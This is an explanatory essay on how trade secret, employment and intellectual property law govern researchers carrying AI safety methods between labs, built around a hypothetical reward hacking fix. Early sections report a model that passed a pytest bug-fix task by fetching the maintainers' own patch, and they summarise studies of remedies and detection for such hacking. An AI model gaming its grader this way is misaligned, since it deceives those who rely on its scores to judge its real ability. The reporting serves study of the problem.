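# How trade secret, employment and intellectual property law limit the spread of AI safety methods between labs

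## How a safety method leaves the lab that made it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models, known as labs, also work on keeping those models from doing harm. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, reports accounts from current and former staff that the labs publish only part of this work. When a researcher who knows an unpublished method takes a job elsewhere, trade secret law, her contracts and the rules on who owns inventions determine how much of it she may use there. Nobody wrote these rules with AI safety in mind, and they generally treat a technique that would make a competitor's model less dangerous the same way as one that would make it more profitable.

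A safety method is a technique, test, dataset or piece of know-how used to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or to find out whether it would. Different kinds of methods can address the same problem, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a task that required fixing a bug in pytest, a program for testing software. The model installed a newer release of pytest and searched its source code for the maintainers' own fix. A patch found this way can pass every test without showing whether the model can repair software.

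Xiaomi's remedy is an example of a training recipe. Its engineers added training examples in which the model notices and corrects its own faulty reasoning. They removed leftover solutions from the practice environments, cut off network access, and had a separate "hack agent" search for loopholes. They patched the loopholes it found and reran it until it found none. During training, any attempt that the grader confirmed as a hack received zero reward.

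An evaluation set is a collection of tasks for measuring the problem, such as the public testbed in *Countdown-Code* (2026). A monitoring classifier is a second model that reads the first model's work and flags suspicious cases. An interpretability tool lets researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of its output. For example, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal representations that tracks shortcut-taking closely enough to detect hacking, then uses the same direction to reduce it.

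A list of failed approaches is also a safety method, since it lets another team skip those experiments. *Countdown-Code* compares several remedies on a small open model. All of them reduced hacking to below 20 percent, but only two preserved the model's performance on the real task: penalizing each detected hack, and filtering hacks out of the earlier training data. A popular alternative, inoculation prompting, did worse. It involves, roughly, telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't pick up cheating as a general habit.

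### Three routes out

Publication is the most open route, since it reaches everyone at once, including universities and labs that the method's developers would not have thought to contact. But published accounts often contain less than they appear to. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide from a company that hosts and trains open models, says that research reports "only show what worked". The guide tries to do better, and explains, for example, why the team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). The finished model trained on eleven trillion. Few papers include this kind of detail. Even Xiaomi's fairly generous account leaves out numbers a rival would want, since the paragraph on the self-correction examples gives neither their quantity nor their share of the training data.

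Organisations can also agree to share. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing and the exchange of alignment methods among the forms an agreement could take, though concerns about competition law may deter labs. A company can also license a method or sign a research contract with a university. In each case, the lab that made the method decides what to share.

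That control weakens when people change jobs, which they do often. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, went from OpenAI to its main rival, Anthropic, and left the industry in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Safety staff move as well. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that a senior OpenAI safety executive had left after several former colleagues had already joined Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained leaving for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. These accounts contain no allegation that anyone took secrets along.

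More such moves may follow. In an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, urged lab researchers who put safety first to leave. They could join LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, to which the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

### Why know-how moves with people

Job changes matter in particular, since a good deal of technical knowledge never gets written down, sometimes because its owners don't realise they have it. The classic study of this, *The TEA Set* (1974) by the sociologist Harry Collins, traced how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By then the inventors were publishing papers, giving talks and receiving visitors. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried.

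Someone building the laser from its circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). That made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser wouldn't fire. Someone who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

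Some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British scientists who felt they were in competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask left without the information.

This is good evidence that written sources can fall short, and weaker evidence that people have to change employers. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved someone spending a longer period at another laboratory, such as on a fellowship or student placement. The rest relied on visits and phone calls. The laser builders needed contact with someone who had already built one, and hiring is one way to get that. Between competing AI labs it may be the main way left, because a safety team can't expect to tour a rival's training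 runs. Collins also thought the case unusually well suited to the argument because it was new and experimental, with much of the skill embodied in visible equipment. With software, a complete copy of the code and data would contain much of what the laser papers left out.

Hiring someone does not guarantee that the new employer learns much. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge transfer was more likely when the engineer's expertise was far from the hiring firm's own, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, a frontier lab with a strong reward hacking team would gain less from hiring another reward hacking researcher than a university or start-up would. But patents record only what firms chose to patent, so they are a poor measure of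 unwritten knowledge.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of recruiting firms took in 73.0 percent of the AI workers who moved, up from 55.8 percent in 2010. The researchers assume that know-how moves with workers, and they define AI jobs by keywords, so their data include staff at Walmart and General Motors as well as Alphabet. They do not examine safety researchers separately. Still, if know-how does move with workers, most of it goes to a small number of employers.

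*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a model can infer experts' unspoken rules from their decisions and explain them in words that help novices. If a lab did this with its own researchers, some of the knowledge that now leaves only in people's heads would be written in documents, which would be easier to copy but also easier to point to in court.

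### Four legal restraints

Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing such a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to disclose or use certain information, which may include more than trade secrets. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a worker from joining or starting a rival for a set time, even if she would use nothing confidential in the new job. California enforces almost none of these terms. Ownership of inventions depends largely on invention assignment, a contract term that transfers a worker's inventions and related rights to the employer. A patent lets the employer stop others from using the method, and copyright lets it stop them from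 copying the code.

All four can bind the researcher. The receiving lab, meaning the company, university or institute that she joins, has signed nothing with her old employer, so the NDA and the non-compete do not bind it. They can still affect it, because a court may keep her from starting work there and the old employer may sue the lab for inducing her to break her contract.

Trade secret law can apply to a lab that has no contract with the secret's owner. Under the federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021), a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when that person "knows or has reason to know" that someone obtained it improperly, and a similar test applies to using or disclosing it. A lab can therefore be liable for material a new employee brings, even if it never asked for it, once it has reason to know where the material came from. Patent and copyright owners can also enforce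 their rights without a contract.

### The running example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at Lab A, in California, has worked on an unpublished training method that reduces reward hacking. She leaves for Lab B, a direct competitor, or, in a second version, for a university. She could take five things with her.

1. The general idea. She knows what kind of training examples to add, and at what stage, so that hacking never takes hold. She could explain it to a colleague in a couple of minutes.
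2. The exact data mix and settings. These include the proportion of each kind of example and the size of the penalty for a detected hack. Such numbers matter a good deal: in *Countdown-Code*, raising the penalty cut a small model's hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of programming problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. She remembers some of the values, and the rest are in Lab A's files.
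3. Which variants failed. Lawyers call this negative know-how, knowledge of what was tried and did not work. She could use it at Lab B without telling anyone anything, simply by never proposing the variants that went nowhere.
4. An internal test set. It contains a large number of tasks with loopholes that Lab A's staff planted on purpose, far too many to memorise. To have it at her next job she would need to copy the files.
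5. A published paper on an earlier version of the method. Anyone can read it. She also knows what Lab A has changed since, and that knowledge belongs under items 1 to 3.

A fix for reward hacking is a dual-use method, meaning it makes a model both safer and more capable or more profitable. A model that does the task properly is also a better product. *On closed-door AI safety research* names this kind of work as something a lab might not want its competitors to have, so Lab A has an ordinary commercial reason to object if she goes to Lab B. The university doesn't compete with Lab A, but its researchers publish. If she published items 1 to 3 there, Lab A would lose the secret to every competitor at once.

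## When a safety method is a trade secret

Under trade secret law, Lab A can stop its former researcher from using an item only if the item meets the legal definition of a trade secret. Congress wrote the federal definition in the U.S. Code in 1996 for criminal cases and revised it in 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act let companies sue in federal court. An item qualifies if it is business, scientific or technical information, its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it has "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people don't know it.

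Nearly every state has a similar law, based on the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model text that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has much the same elements in different words, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU.

Almost any kind of information can be a trade secret. Congress listed "methods, techniques, processes, procedures, programs, or codes" among its examples, and the definition applies whether or not the information is written down. A training recipe, a test set, a monitoring classifier and a list of failed experiments all fit. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, includes memorised information if it meets the rest of the definition. A researcher remains free to use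 her general skill and knowledge.

### Who must not know it

A method is not a trade secret if the people who could profit from it already know it, even if the public has never heard of it. The uniform act's drafters gave the example of a way of casting metal that every foundry knows but the public does not. They also accepted that developers who find the same method independently can each hold it as a secret, so a method can be a trade secret even when several companies know it.

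The people who could profit from a reward hacking fix are mainly the staff of a few large labs. If all of those labs already use the fix, Lab A has no trade secret in it. If only two use it, each probably has a trade secret in it. Since labs don't publish everything they do, Lab A may not know which is true until an opponent has to hand over documents in a lawsuit.

Information also falls outside the federal definition of a trade secret if others could readily find it out by proper means. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the company claiming the secret has to prove that they couldn't. Three senior engineers had left Comet for its competitor XP Power with thousands of confidential documents and produced complete designs there in nine days, according to *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* (Wiseman and Weikel, 2026).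 The jury found for Comet, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable. The jury also had to consider what XP or anyone else could have worked out, not just what XP actually did. Comet has since applied to the US Supreme Court for more time.

California left the "readily ascertainable" test out of its definition of a trade secret, so the defendant there has to prove that the information was easy to find, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* explains. An owner suing under California law in state court must identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand evidence. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2025 that the owner doesn't have to do this at the outset of a purely federal claim. A researcher facing only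 a federal claim might therefore not know at first exactly what Lab A thinks she took.

Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expects courts to start judging whether information is easy to find by what an AI system could discover, instead of by a person's time, effort and expense. His main example is a customer list that once took hundreds of hours of phone calls to compile. The same reasoning could apply to training settings. If an AI agent can find a good penalty size by running a few dozen cheap experiments over a weekend, Lab A will have trouble proving in federal court that the number wasn't readily ascertainable. Lab A has a much stronger case if each experiment needs a full-scale training run.

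### Whether safety has economic value

To qualify as a trade secret, a method must be valuable because it is secret. This requirement is harder to apply to safety methods than to most technology, because a safety method can be extremely useful to the world but worth very little to Lab A as a secret.

Courts usually set a low threshold for economic value. Sprankling cites the Iowa Supreme Court's test, under which information has value if a competitor would find it useful and would have to spend money and time to reproduce it. Many safety methods easily meet this test, including a fix for reward hacking, since companies pay for models that do the task properly. Regulation adds to the value because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab with a cheap way of doing this saves money that its rivals must spend.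 The value can also be potential, so Lab A doesn't need to have earned anything from the method yet.

But some methods add costs and give a lab little commercial advantage. Suppose Lab A has a classifier that screens every answer for help with making biological weapons. The classifier uses computing power and occasionally blocks a legitimate biologist, and few customers would choose a model because of it. Lab A would lose few, if any, sales if a rival copied it. Lab A might even benefit, because a disaster involving any lab's model could bring tighter rules for all of them.

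A lab in that position could have the same problem as the software company Yield Dynamics in *Yield Dynamics, Inc. v. Tea Systems Corporation*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2007. A former employee had reused some of the company's code in new products. The trial court found that the code lacked the value a trade secret must have, and the company lost its appeal. According to Quimbee's *Yield Dynamics v. Tea Systems Corp*, the reasons included that the former employee gained relatively little by reusing the code instead of rewriting it, and that his products didn't compete with the company's.

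The argument that a safety method has value should still succeed most of the time. A rival that wants a bioweapons classifier, or needs one to satisfy a regulator, would save the cost of developing it by obtaining another lab's method, and that saving is enough under the Iowa formula. The argument against value is strongest for a method that nobody has to use and no competitor wants, but a lab would seldom sue over such a method.

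Secrecy can also serve safety. Publishing a classifier's rules helps people evade it, and publishing a test set lets labs train on the answers. These may be good reasons for secrecy, but in an American court Lab A would have to argue that the secrecy has economic value. The EU test is probably a little easier to meet. The Directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable when its misuse would undermine the holder's "scientific and technical potential", and a safety team's unpublished research fits that description well.

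### Negative know-how

Knowledge of what failed can be a trade secret under the uniform act. An older American definition required a business to use its secret continuously, and businesses don't put failures into their products. The act's drafters dropped that requirement, and their comment expressly includes what a company learns from long and costly research showing that a process "will not work". They cited a case in which a court made a company pay for the development costs it had saved on a product it never marketed.

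That reasoning applies well to AI training, where a failed experiment can use as much computing power as a successful one. If Lab A tried forty ways of penalising reward hacking and thirty-seven damaged the model, a competitor that knows which ones failed can avoid most of the computing expense.

Misuse of the secret is hard to prove. A researcher who stays silent when a colleague suggests a promising idea has disclosed nothing, and one who steers the team away from it may not be aware of why. Lab A would need indirect evidence, such as records showing that Lab B went straight to one of the three variants that worked. The form of the knowledge also matters. A table of results from forty runs looks like a secret, while a feeling that large penalties tend to backfire looks more like experience.

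### Reasonable measures

Owners need only make reasonable efforts to keep a trade secret. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives as examples telling employees that the trade secret exists, restricting access to people who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to AI companies by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends modern equivalents, including confidentiality agreements, access limited to what each role requires, and checks of security logs when someone leaves.

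A large lab probably meets this standard for its training code. Its safety work may have a weaker claim, because test sets go to outside evaluators and researchers discuss unfinished results at workshops. A lab can share a method under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, but it usually loses protection for whatever it reveals in a talk to academics who haven't agreed to confidentiality. A court might or might not protect a document that Lab A marked confidential but left open to every employee.

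### How secrecy ends

Publication ends secrecy only for what it reveals. Any lab may now use the self-correction technique in Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6, for example, but the quantities that the report leaves out can remain secret as long as they are valuable and hard to work out. Sprankling notes that a secret is not readily ascertainable merely because someone could in theory reconstruct it from scattered published references. The test in the EU Directive has a similar effect, since it turns on whether the "precise configuration and assembly" of the parts is generally known. Partial publication still weakens the claim to the rest, because a team that knows the technique has far fewer settings to try.

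Independent discovery is lawful. If Lab B's own staff develop the same fix before the researcher arrives, Lab B may use, sell or publish it. Lab A's secret survives as long as Lab B also keeps the fix secret. Lab B has reason to keep dated records of its experiments so that it can show it found the fix independently.

Reverse engineering, or working backwards from a finished product to how it was made, is also lawful. The uniform act's drafters cited a case in which a camera maker could not claim its design as a secret, because it sold the camera freely and a buyer could take it apart and understand it in several days. Customers of a hosted model have much less to take apart. They send text to the lab's servers and get text back, while the model's internal numbers, training data and monitoring systems stay with the lab. A customer may notice that the model rarely cheats on programming tasks,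 but many combinations of training data, penalties and filters could produce that behaviour. An internal test set never appears in the product. Even if Lab A released the model for anyone to download, outsiders could study its internals but could not read the data mix from them.

Someone could try to learn more by sending a hosted model millions of questions, but the sheer number may create legal trouble. In *Compulife*, a case Sprankling discusses, a competitor's bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court said that taking more data than any human could might be improper, even though each quote was free to view. Compulife had no licence terms against automated collection, and Sprankling thinks a breach of such terms would clearly have been improper. Labs commonly restrict reverse engineering in their terms of service. Those terms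 could also matter in the EU, where the Directive allows reverse engineering only by someone who is under no valid legal duty to refrain from it.

### Why labs prefer secrecy to patents

A training method is so hard to work out from the product that a lab can often keep it secret for as long as it stays useful. A patent would require the lab to publish the method in exchange for a right that lasts about twenty years. The uniform act's drafters recognized that if a court later invalidates the patent, the inventor has disclosed the method to competitors and has nothing in return. A patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce, since any infringement would take place inside a rival's data centre.

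AI research has an additional problem with patents because, under US law, an invention made by AI qualifies only if a human contributed significantly. Sprankling argues that trade secret law, by contrast, can protect valuable information that a machine produced. As labs hand more of their experiments to AI agents, more of their methods could end up protected only by secrecy, or not at all. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October 2026, reports lawyers' view that competition for engineers and the relative lack of other intellectual property protection are pushing AI companies towards trade secret suits. Counihan and colleagues write that trade secrets are often "the core differentiator" between AI companies. Lawyers who sell this kind of advice have an interest in saying so, but AI companies do have incentives to rely on trade secrets.

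### Misappropriation and its consequences

The researcher learned Lab A's method lawfully on the job, so she risks a claim of improper acquisition mainly if she copies files to take with her. For what she remembers, the greater risk is disclosing or using it. Either is unlawful without Lab A's consent if she knew, or had reason to know, that she had learned the method under a duty to keep it secret. A good motive is no defence to a civil claim. Telling Lab B how to stop its model from cheating is a disclosure even if she does it only to make the model safer.

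Lab A can then ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding her to use or reveal the secret. Under the federal statute, the order cannot stop her from taking the new job, and any conditions on that job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". Under the uniform act, the order should last only long enough to remove the head start she gave Lab B. If Lab B would have needed six months to find the fix by itself, the order should last about six months.

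Federal law also allows a judge, in exceptional circumstances, to let the use of a trade secret continue in return for a reasonable royalty instead of banning it. The uniform act's drafters counted an overriding public interest as one such circumstance. They cited a 1967 New York case in which the court refused to block the supply of an aircraft weapons control system because doing so would have endangered American military personnel in Vietnam. Lab B could argue that it should be allowed to keep using a safety method, and pay a royalty, because removing the method from a model already in use would put people at risk. This argument would be more persuasive for the bioweapons classifier than for a method that addresses reward hacking in a coding tool, where it would be weak.

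A court can award the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the wrongdoer not already counted in that loss, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead. For willful and malicious misappropriation, it may add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice that amount and may award attorney's fees. Comet won $20 million in compensation, $20 million in punitive damages, a permanent injunction and more than $17 million in fees, but lost all of it on appeal, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*. If a safety method brings in no revenue, Lab A would struggle to show lost sales and would probably claim the research costs that Lab B avoided.

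The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some misappropriation a crime. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years and applies when the person intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government. A researcher who published Lab A's failed experiments so that everyone could avoid them could argue against a theft charge that she sought no economic benefit for anyone, but she couldn't use that argument in a civil case.

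The most prominent recent AI prosecution involved Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal account, and founded an AI company in China while still at Google (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller,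 *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026), and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case involved large-scale copying for a new business, so it offers little guidance about a researcher who leaves with a safety technique in her memory.

### The five items

1. **The general idea is probably not a trade secret.** Other labs have published similar ideas, including Xiaomi's training examples for self-correction, and an expert who heard that Lab A had solved the problem with training data might guess the rest. But an idea can be a secret even if it takes only two minutes to explain. If Lab A can show that competitors had looked for this one and missed it, a court could protect it.

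2. **The exact data mix and settings are a trade secret in most circumstances.** They are specific, costly to find and directly useful to a competitor, and it makes no difference that she remembers some of the values. Lab B's best reply would be that a competent team could find equally good numbers quickly. A court could accept that for a penalty size that a few small experiments would reveal. It is less likely to do so for a mix of many kinds of training data tuned over months.

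3. **The failed variants can be a trade secret, but this is the least predictable of the five.** Detailed results have a good claim. Broad lessons may count as part of her general skill and knowledge, and anything that *Countdown-Code* has already reported, such as the weak showing of inoculation prompting, is free for anyone to use. Even if she is using a protected secret, Lab A may be unable to prove it.

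4. **The internal test set is a trade secret, provided Lab A has guarded it.** Building it took work, nobody outside can reconstruct it from the product, and a competitor could use it straight away. Copying the files in breach of her duty of secrecy would be improper acquisition, even if she never opened them at Lab B. The likeliest weakness is carelessness, for instance if Lab A had sent the set to outside testers with no promise of confidentiality.

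5. **The published paper is not a trade secret.** She may use everything in it at Lab B, though a patent could still restrict the method. The difficulty is in separating the paper from what she knows about later versions. If she corrects a setting in the published recipe because she remembers that Lab A changed it, she is using item 2.

All five verdicts are the same if she joins the university, because the definition of a trade secret depends on who could profit from the information, and Lab A's competitors still could. Damages might be lower because the university has no commercial interest and would have little gain to give up, but publishing the settings could make Lab A's loss larger than if she had told only Lab B.

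## What a researcher may carry in her head

Lab A's researcher may be free to use some of what she knows even if it is secret and valuable. The general skill and knowledge a worker gains in a job are hers to use anywhere, even if her employer paid for the learning. Massachusetts courts have followed this rule since at least 1912, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets*. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, found that courts in all fifty states accept it, although no trade secret statute states it explicitly.

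The rule fits awkwardly with the rest of trade secret law. An employer can tell its staff a secret without losing protection, and Lab A has to, because its researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. But people get better at their profession partly by working with such secrets. After a few years, Lab A's way of fixing reward hacking may have become this researcher's normal way of thinking about the problem.

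### Where courts draw the line

The standard American summary of the law is in section 42 of the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a digest of case law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. According to its commentary, information specific to one business is more likely to be a trade secret than information that skilled people across the industry have. Courts also consider how much the employer and the employee each contributed to the information, and whether the employee took documents when she left. If the information is so closely tied to her working experience that she couldn't get a job suited to her qualifications without using it, courts will ordinarily let her use it.

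In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the former chief chemist of a cleaning products maker use formulas he had worked out there in his new job at a competitor. It did so largely because he had developed them through his own skill, with little help from the company. A frontier lab could easily distinguish its case from Greenberg's, since a fix for reward hacking usually depends on the lab's models, computing power and other staff. Murphy (2021), in *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs*, proposes that general skill and knowledge should expressly include an employee's own creative work. That would help a researcher who invented Lab A's method more than one who only ran it.

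In *AMP v. Fleischhacker* (1987), the federal appeals court in Chicago distinguished general skills from an employer's "particularized plans or processes" that competitors don't know. Lab A's exact data mix is a particularized process, while the habit of looking for loopholes in a practice environment before trusting the scores is a general skill. Much knowledge falls between the two. *Distinguishing Between an Employee's General Knowledge and Trade Secrets* (1994) says the line is especially hard to draw for sophisticated employees in highly technical jobs, which would include nearly everyone on a frontier safety team.

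English judges have a category for some of this middle ground. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, decided in 1984, a sales manager had left a poultry company to sell fresh chicken in competition with it. The trial judge, Goulding, divided what a departing employee knows into three classes:

- Trivial or public information, which the employee may use at any time.
- Confidential information that, once learned, stays in the employee's head and becomes part of his skill. He must not use it elsewhere while he has the job, but may use it to compete after leaving.
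- Specific trade secrets, which he may never use for anyone else's benefit, even if he could not help learning them by heart.

The company lost both the case and the appeal. *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a note on the appeal, records that the judges told courts to consider whether the job routinely involved confidential material, what kind of information it was, and whether the employer had impressed its confidentiality on the employee. They also asked whether the information could "be easily isolated" from what the employee was free to use. Lab A's test set is easy to isolate because it sits in its own folder, but a researcher's sense of how heavily she can penalise a model before it stops trying is mixed up with everything else she knows about reinforcement learning.

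English policy favours the employee in doubtful cases. In *Thomas v Farr*, the Court of Appeal approved a judge's statement that workers should be able to use all their acquired skill and knowledge for a new employer, even if some of it was once secret. When that policy conflicts with the employer's right to restrain misuse, the policy prevails, according to NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint of Trade* (2007).

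The mobility clause of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, Article 1(3), bars anyone from relying on the Directive to limit employees' use of information that isn't a trade secret, or of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". The Directive's definition of a trade secret may still be wider than the older English one. Gowling WLG's *Trade Secrets Directive Has Not Changed* explains that in *Trailfinders* an English judge read it as covering Goulding's middle class too. But that case was about client data, some of which employees had copied from a travel company's systems, so it is weak authority for restricting a researcher's use of what she has absorbed through her work.

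### Memorising a secret is no defence

A researcher who leaves every file behind can still be liable for using secrets she remembers. Murphy (2023) points out in *Can't Get It out of My Head* that the federal statute and the uniform act don't mention memory in their definitions of misappropriation. But courts have long held people liable for secrets they memorised. In *Nowogroski*, a 1999 Washington case, two former employees of an insurance agency had behaved similarly, but one of them, Rieck, said he had remembered his top fifty customers. The trial court excluded damages for what he had memorised. The state's supreme court thought it unfair that the two men should pay such different amounts, and refused to treat memorised information differently.

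The rule is sensible for a data mix. A dozen proportions and a penalty size are easy to memorise, so without the rule anyone with a good memory could take the recipe. Under English law, an employee who deliberately memorises a customer list to use after leaving breaches the duty of good faith while still employed.

Still, knowing a secret is different from using it. A New York court said in 1911 that it could not make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". In *Cargill v. Kuan*, a former employee had downloaded confidential files, but the court refused to infer from the downloads or from what he knew that he threatened to disclose the information. It required proof that he could readily recall the information or was using it, according to Mintz's *Do You Really Own Your Employees' Knowledge* (2016). A federal judge in California applied a similar principle in February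 2026 to xAI's claims against OpenAI. xAI alleged that an engineer had taken its source code before joining OpenAI, but not that he had used it there, and the judge held that "mere possession" was not enough, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic's *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The judge allowed xAI to amend its complaint, and it did so in March.

The quantity of information can also show that it didn't come from memory. In the *Trailfinders* appeal, one list gave the names, addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers of 313 people. Wiggin reports that the judges agreed nobody could have carried all that in their head. If a few hundred of Lab A's test tasks turned up at Lab B, a court could draw the same conclusion, but a single penalty value would prove very little.

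Taste, as researchers call their sense of which experiments are worth running, is a harder problem. Murphy distinguishes information a person memorised on purpose from information she recalls and can trace to its source, recalls without thinking of the source, or wrongly believes is her own idea. Taste probably consists largely of the last two. For example, someone who has watched dozens of penalty schemes damage a model may dislike the next one before she can explain why.

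Murphy would generally excuse a researcher who reuses a remembered idea that she sincerely thinks is her own. The statutes require that a person "knows or has reason to know" about the breach of confidence, and she doesn't know. But "reason to know" is a looser standard than actual knowledge, and a researcher who spent two years on the project may well meet it. Murphy also acknowledges that courts apply the requirement inconsistently and sometimes ignore it.

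### The dispute over human capital

Hrdy thinks courts endorse the exclusion for general skill and then misapply it. Many treat information as the employer's whenever it is not generally known outside the company and the employee did not know it before she took the job. This test overlooks information that is secret but still part of a worker's profession. Under it, nearly everything the researcher first learned at Lab A would belong to Lab A unless other labs also knew it.

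Intellectual property once covered mainly the outputs of innovation, such as inventions and written works. In *The New Cognitive Property*, Lobel (2015) makes the broader complaint that the law now also lets companies control the inputs, including skill, experience, professional relationships and creativity. Graves (2025), who teaches and also represents clients in Silicon Valley, warns that employers may use loose language in two recent rulings to claim more than the statutes allow. Other rulings restrict what employers can claim. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Injunctions Become Patent Noncompetes* (2026) concludes from a California decision that an injunction shouldn't stop a former technical employee from using public information or general expertise.

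There is a good case for strong protection, though, and part of it applies directly to safety work. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that trade secret law encourages companies to share information, because a company that can rely on the courts has less need to restrict access. Pedraza-Fariña (2017), in *Spill Your Trade Secrets*, sets out the related prediction that companies without protection would spend too much on guarding secrets, tell each employee less and invest less in staff training. Safety researchers need unusually wide access, including to training data and unreleased models. If a lab expected every departing employee to take its secrets to a rival, it might keep its safety team away from training runs, which would probably make its models less safe.

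Pedraza-Fariña disputes that prediction, because companies in some industries respond to secrets being hard to keep by exchanging information instead of guarding it more closely. Frontier labs could do either. Even if the prediction is right, it mostly supports protecting recipes and files. It is a much weaker reason to control a researcher's judgement, which Lab A has to let her develop if it wants good research from her.

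### Inevitable disclosure

An employer can sometimes go to court before a former worker has used any of its trade secrets. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may restrict the worker's new job because she could not do it without using those secrets.

The leading case is *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and accepted a senior job at Quaker, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's sports drink. Redmond knew PepsiCo's prices, marketing plans and planned spending against competitors for the coming year. He had promised Quaker in writing not to disclose anyone else's confidential information. The trial judge nevertheless concluded that he would rely on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", and barred him from the job for about five months. The federal appeals court in Chicago compared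 PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team with the playbook just before the big game, and upheld the order.

The decision is narrower than that image suggests. The appeals court repeated its view from *AMP* that taking a similar job with a competitor isn't enough by itself to show that an employee will inevitably use trade secrets. It also relied on the trial judge's distrust of Redmond, who had told PepsiCo he was still considering an offer he had already accepted. The order keeping him from the new job lasted only until May 1995, when many of PepsiCo's plans for that year would have been losing their value. A training method could stay useful for longer. In passing, the court cited another appeals court's view that even an employee acting in good faith would struggle to keep his knowledge of a manufacturing technique out of his work. The reward hacking researcher would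 probably have much the same difficulty.

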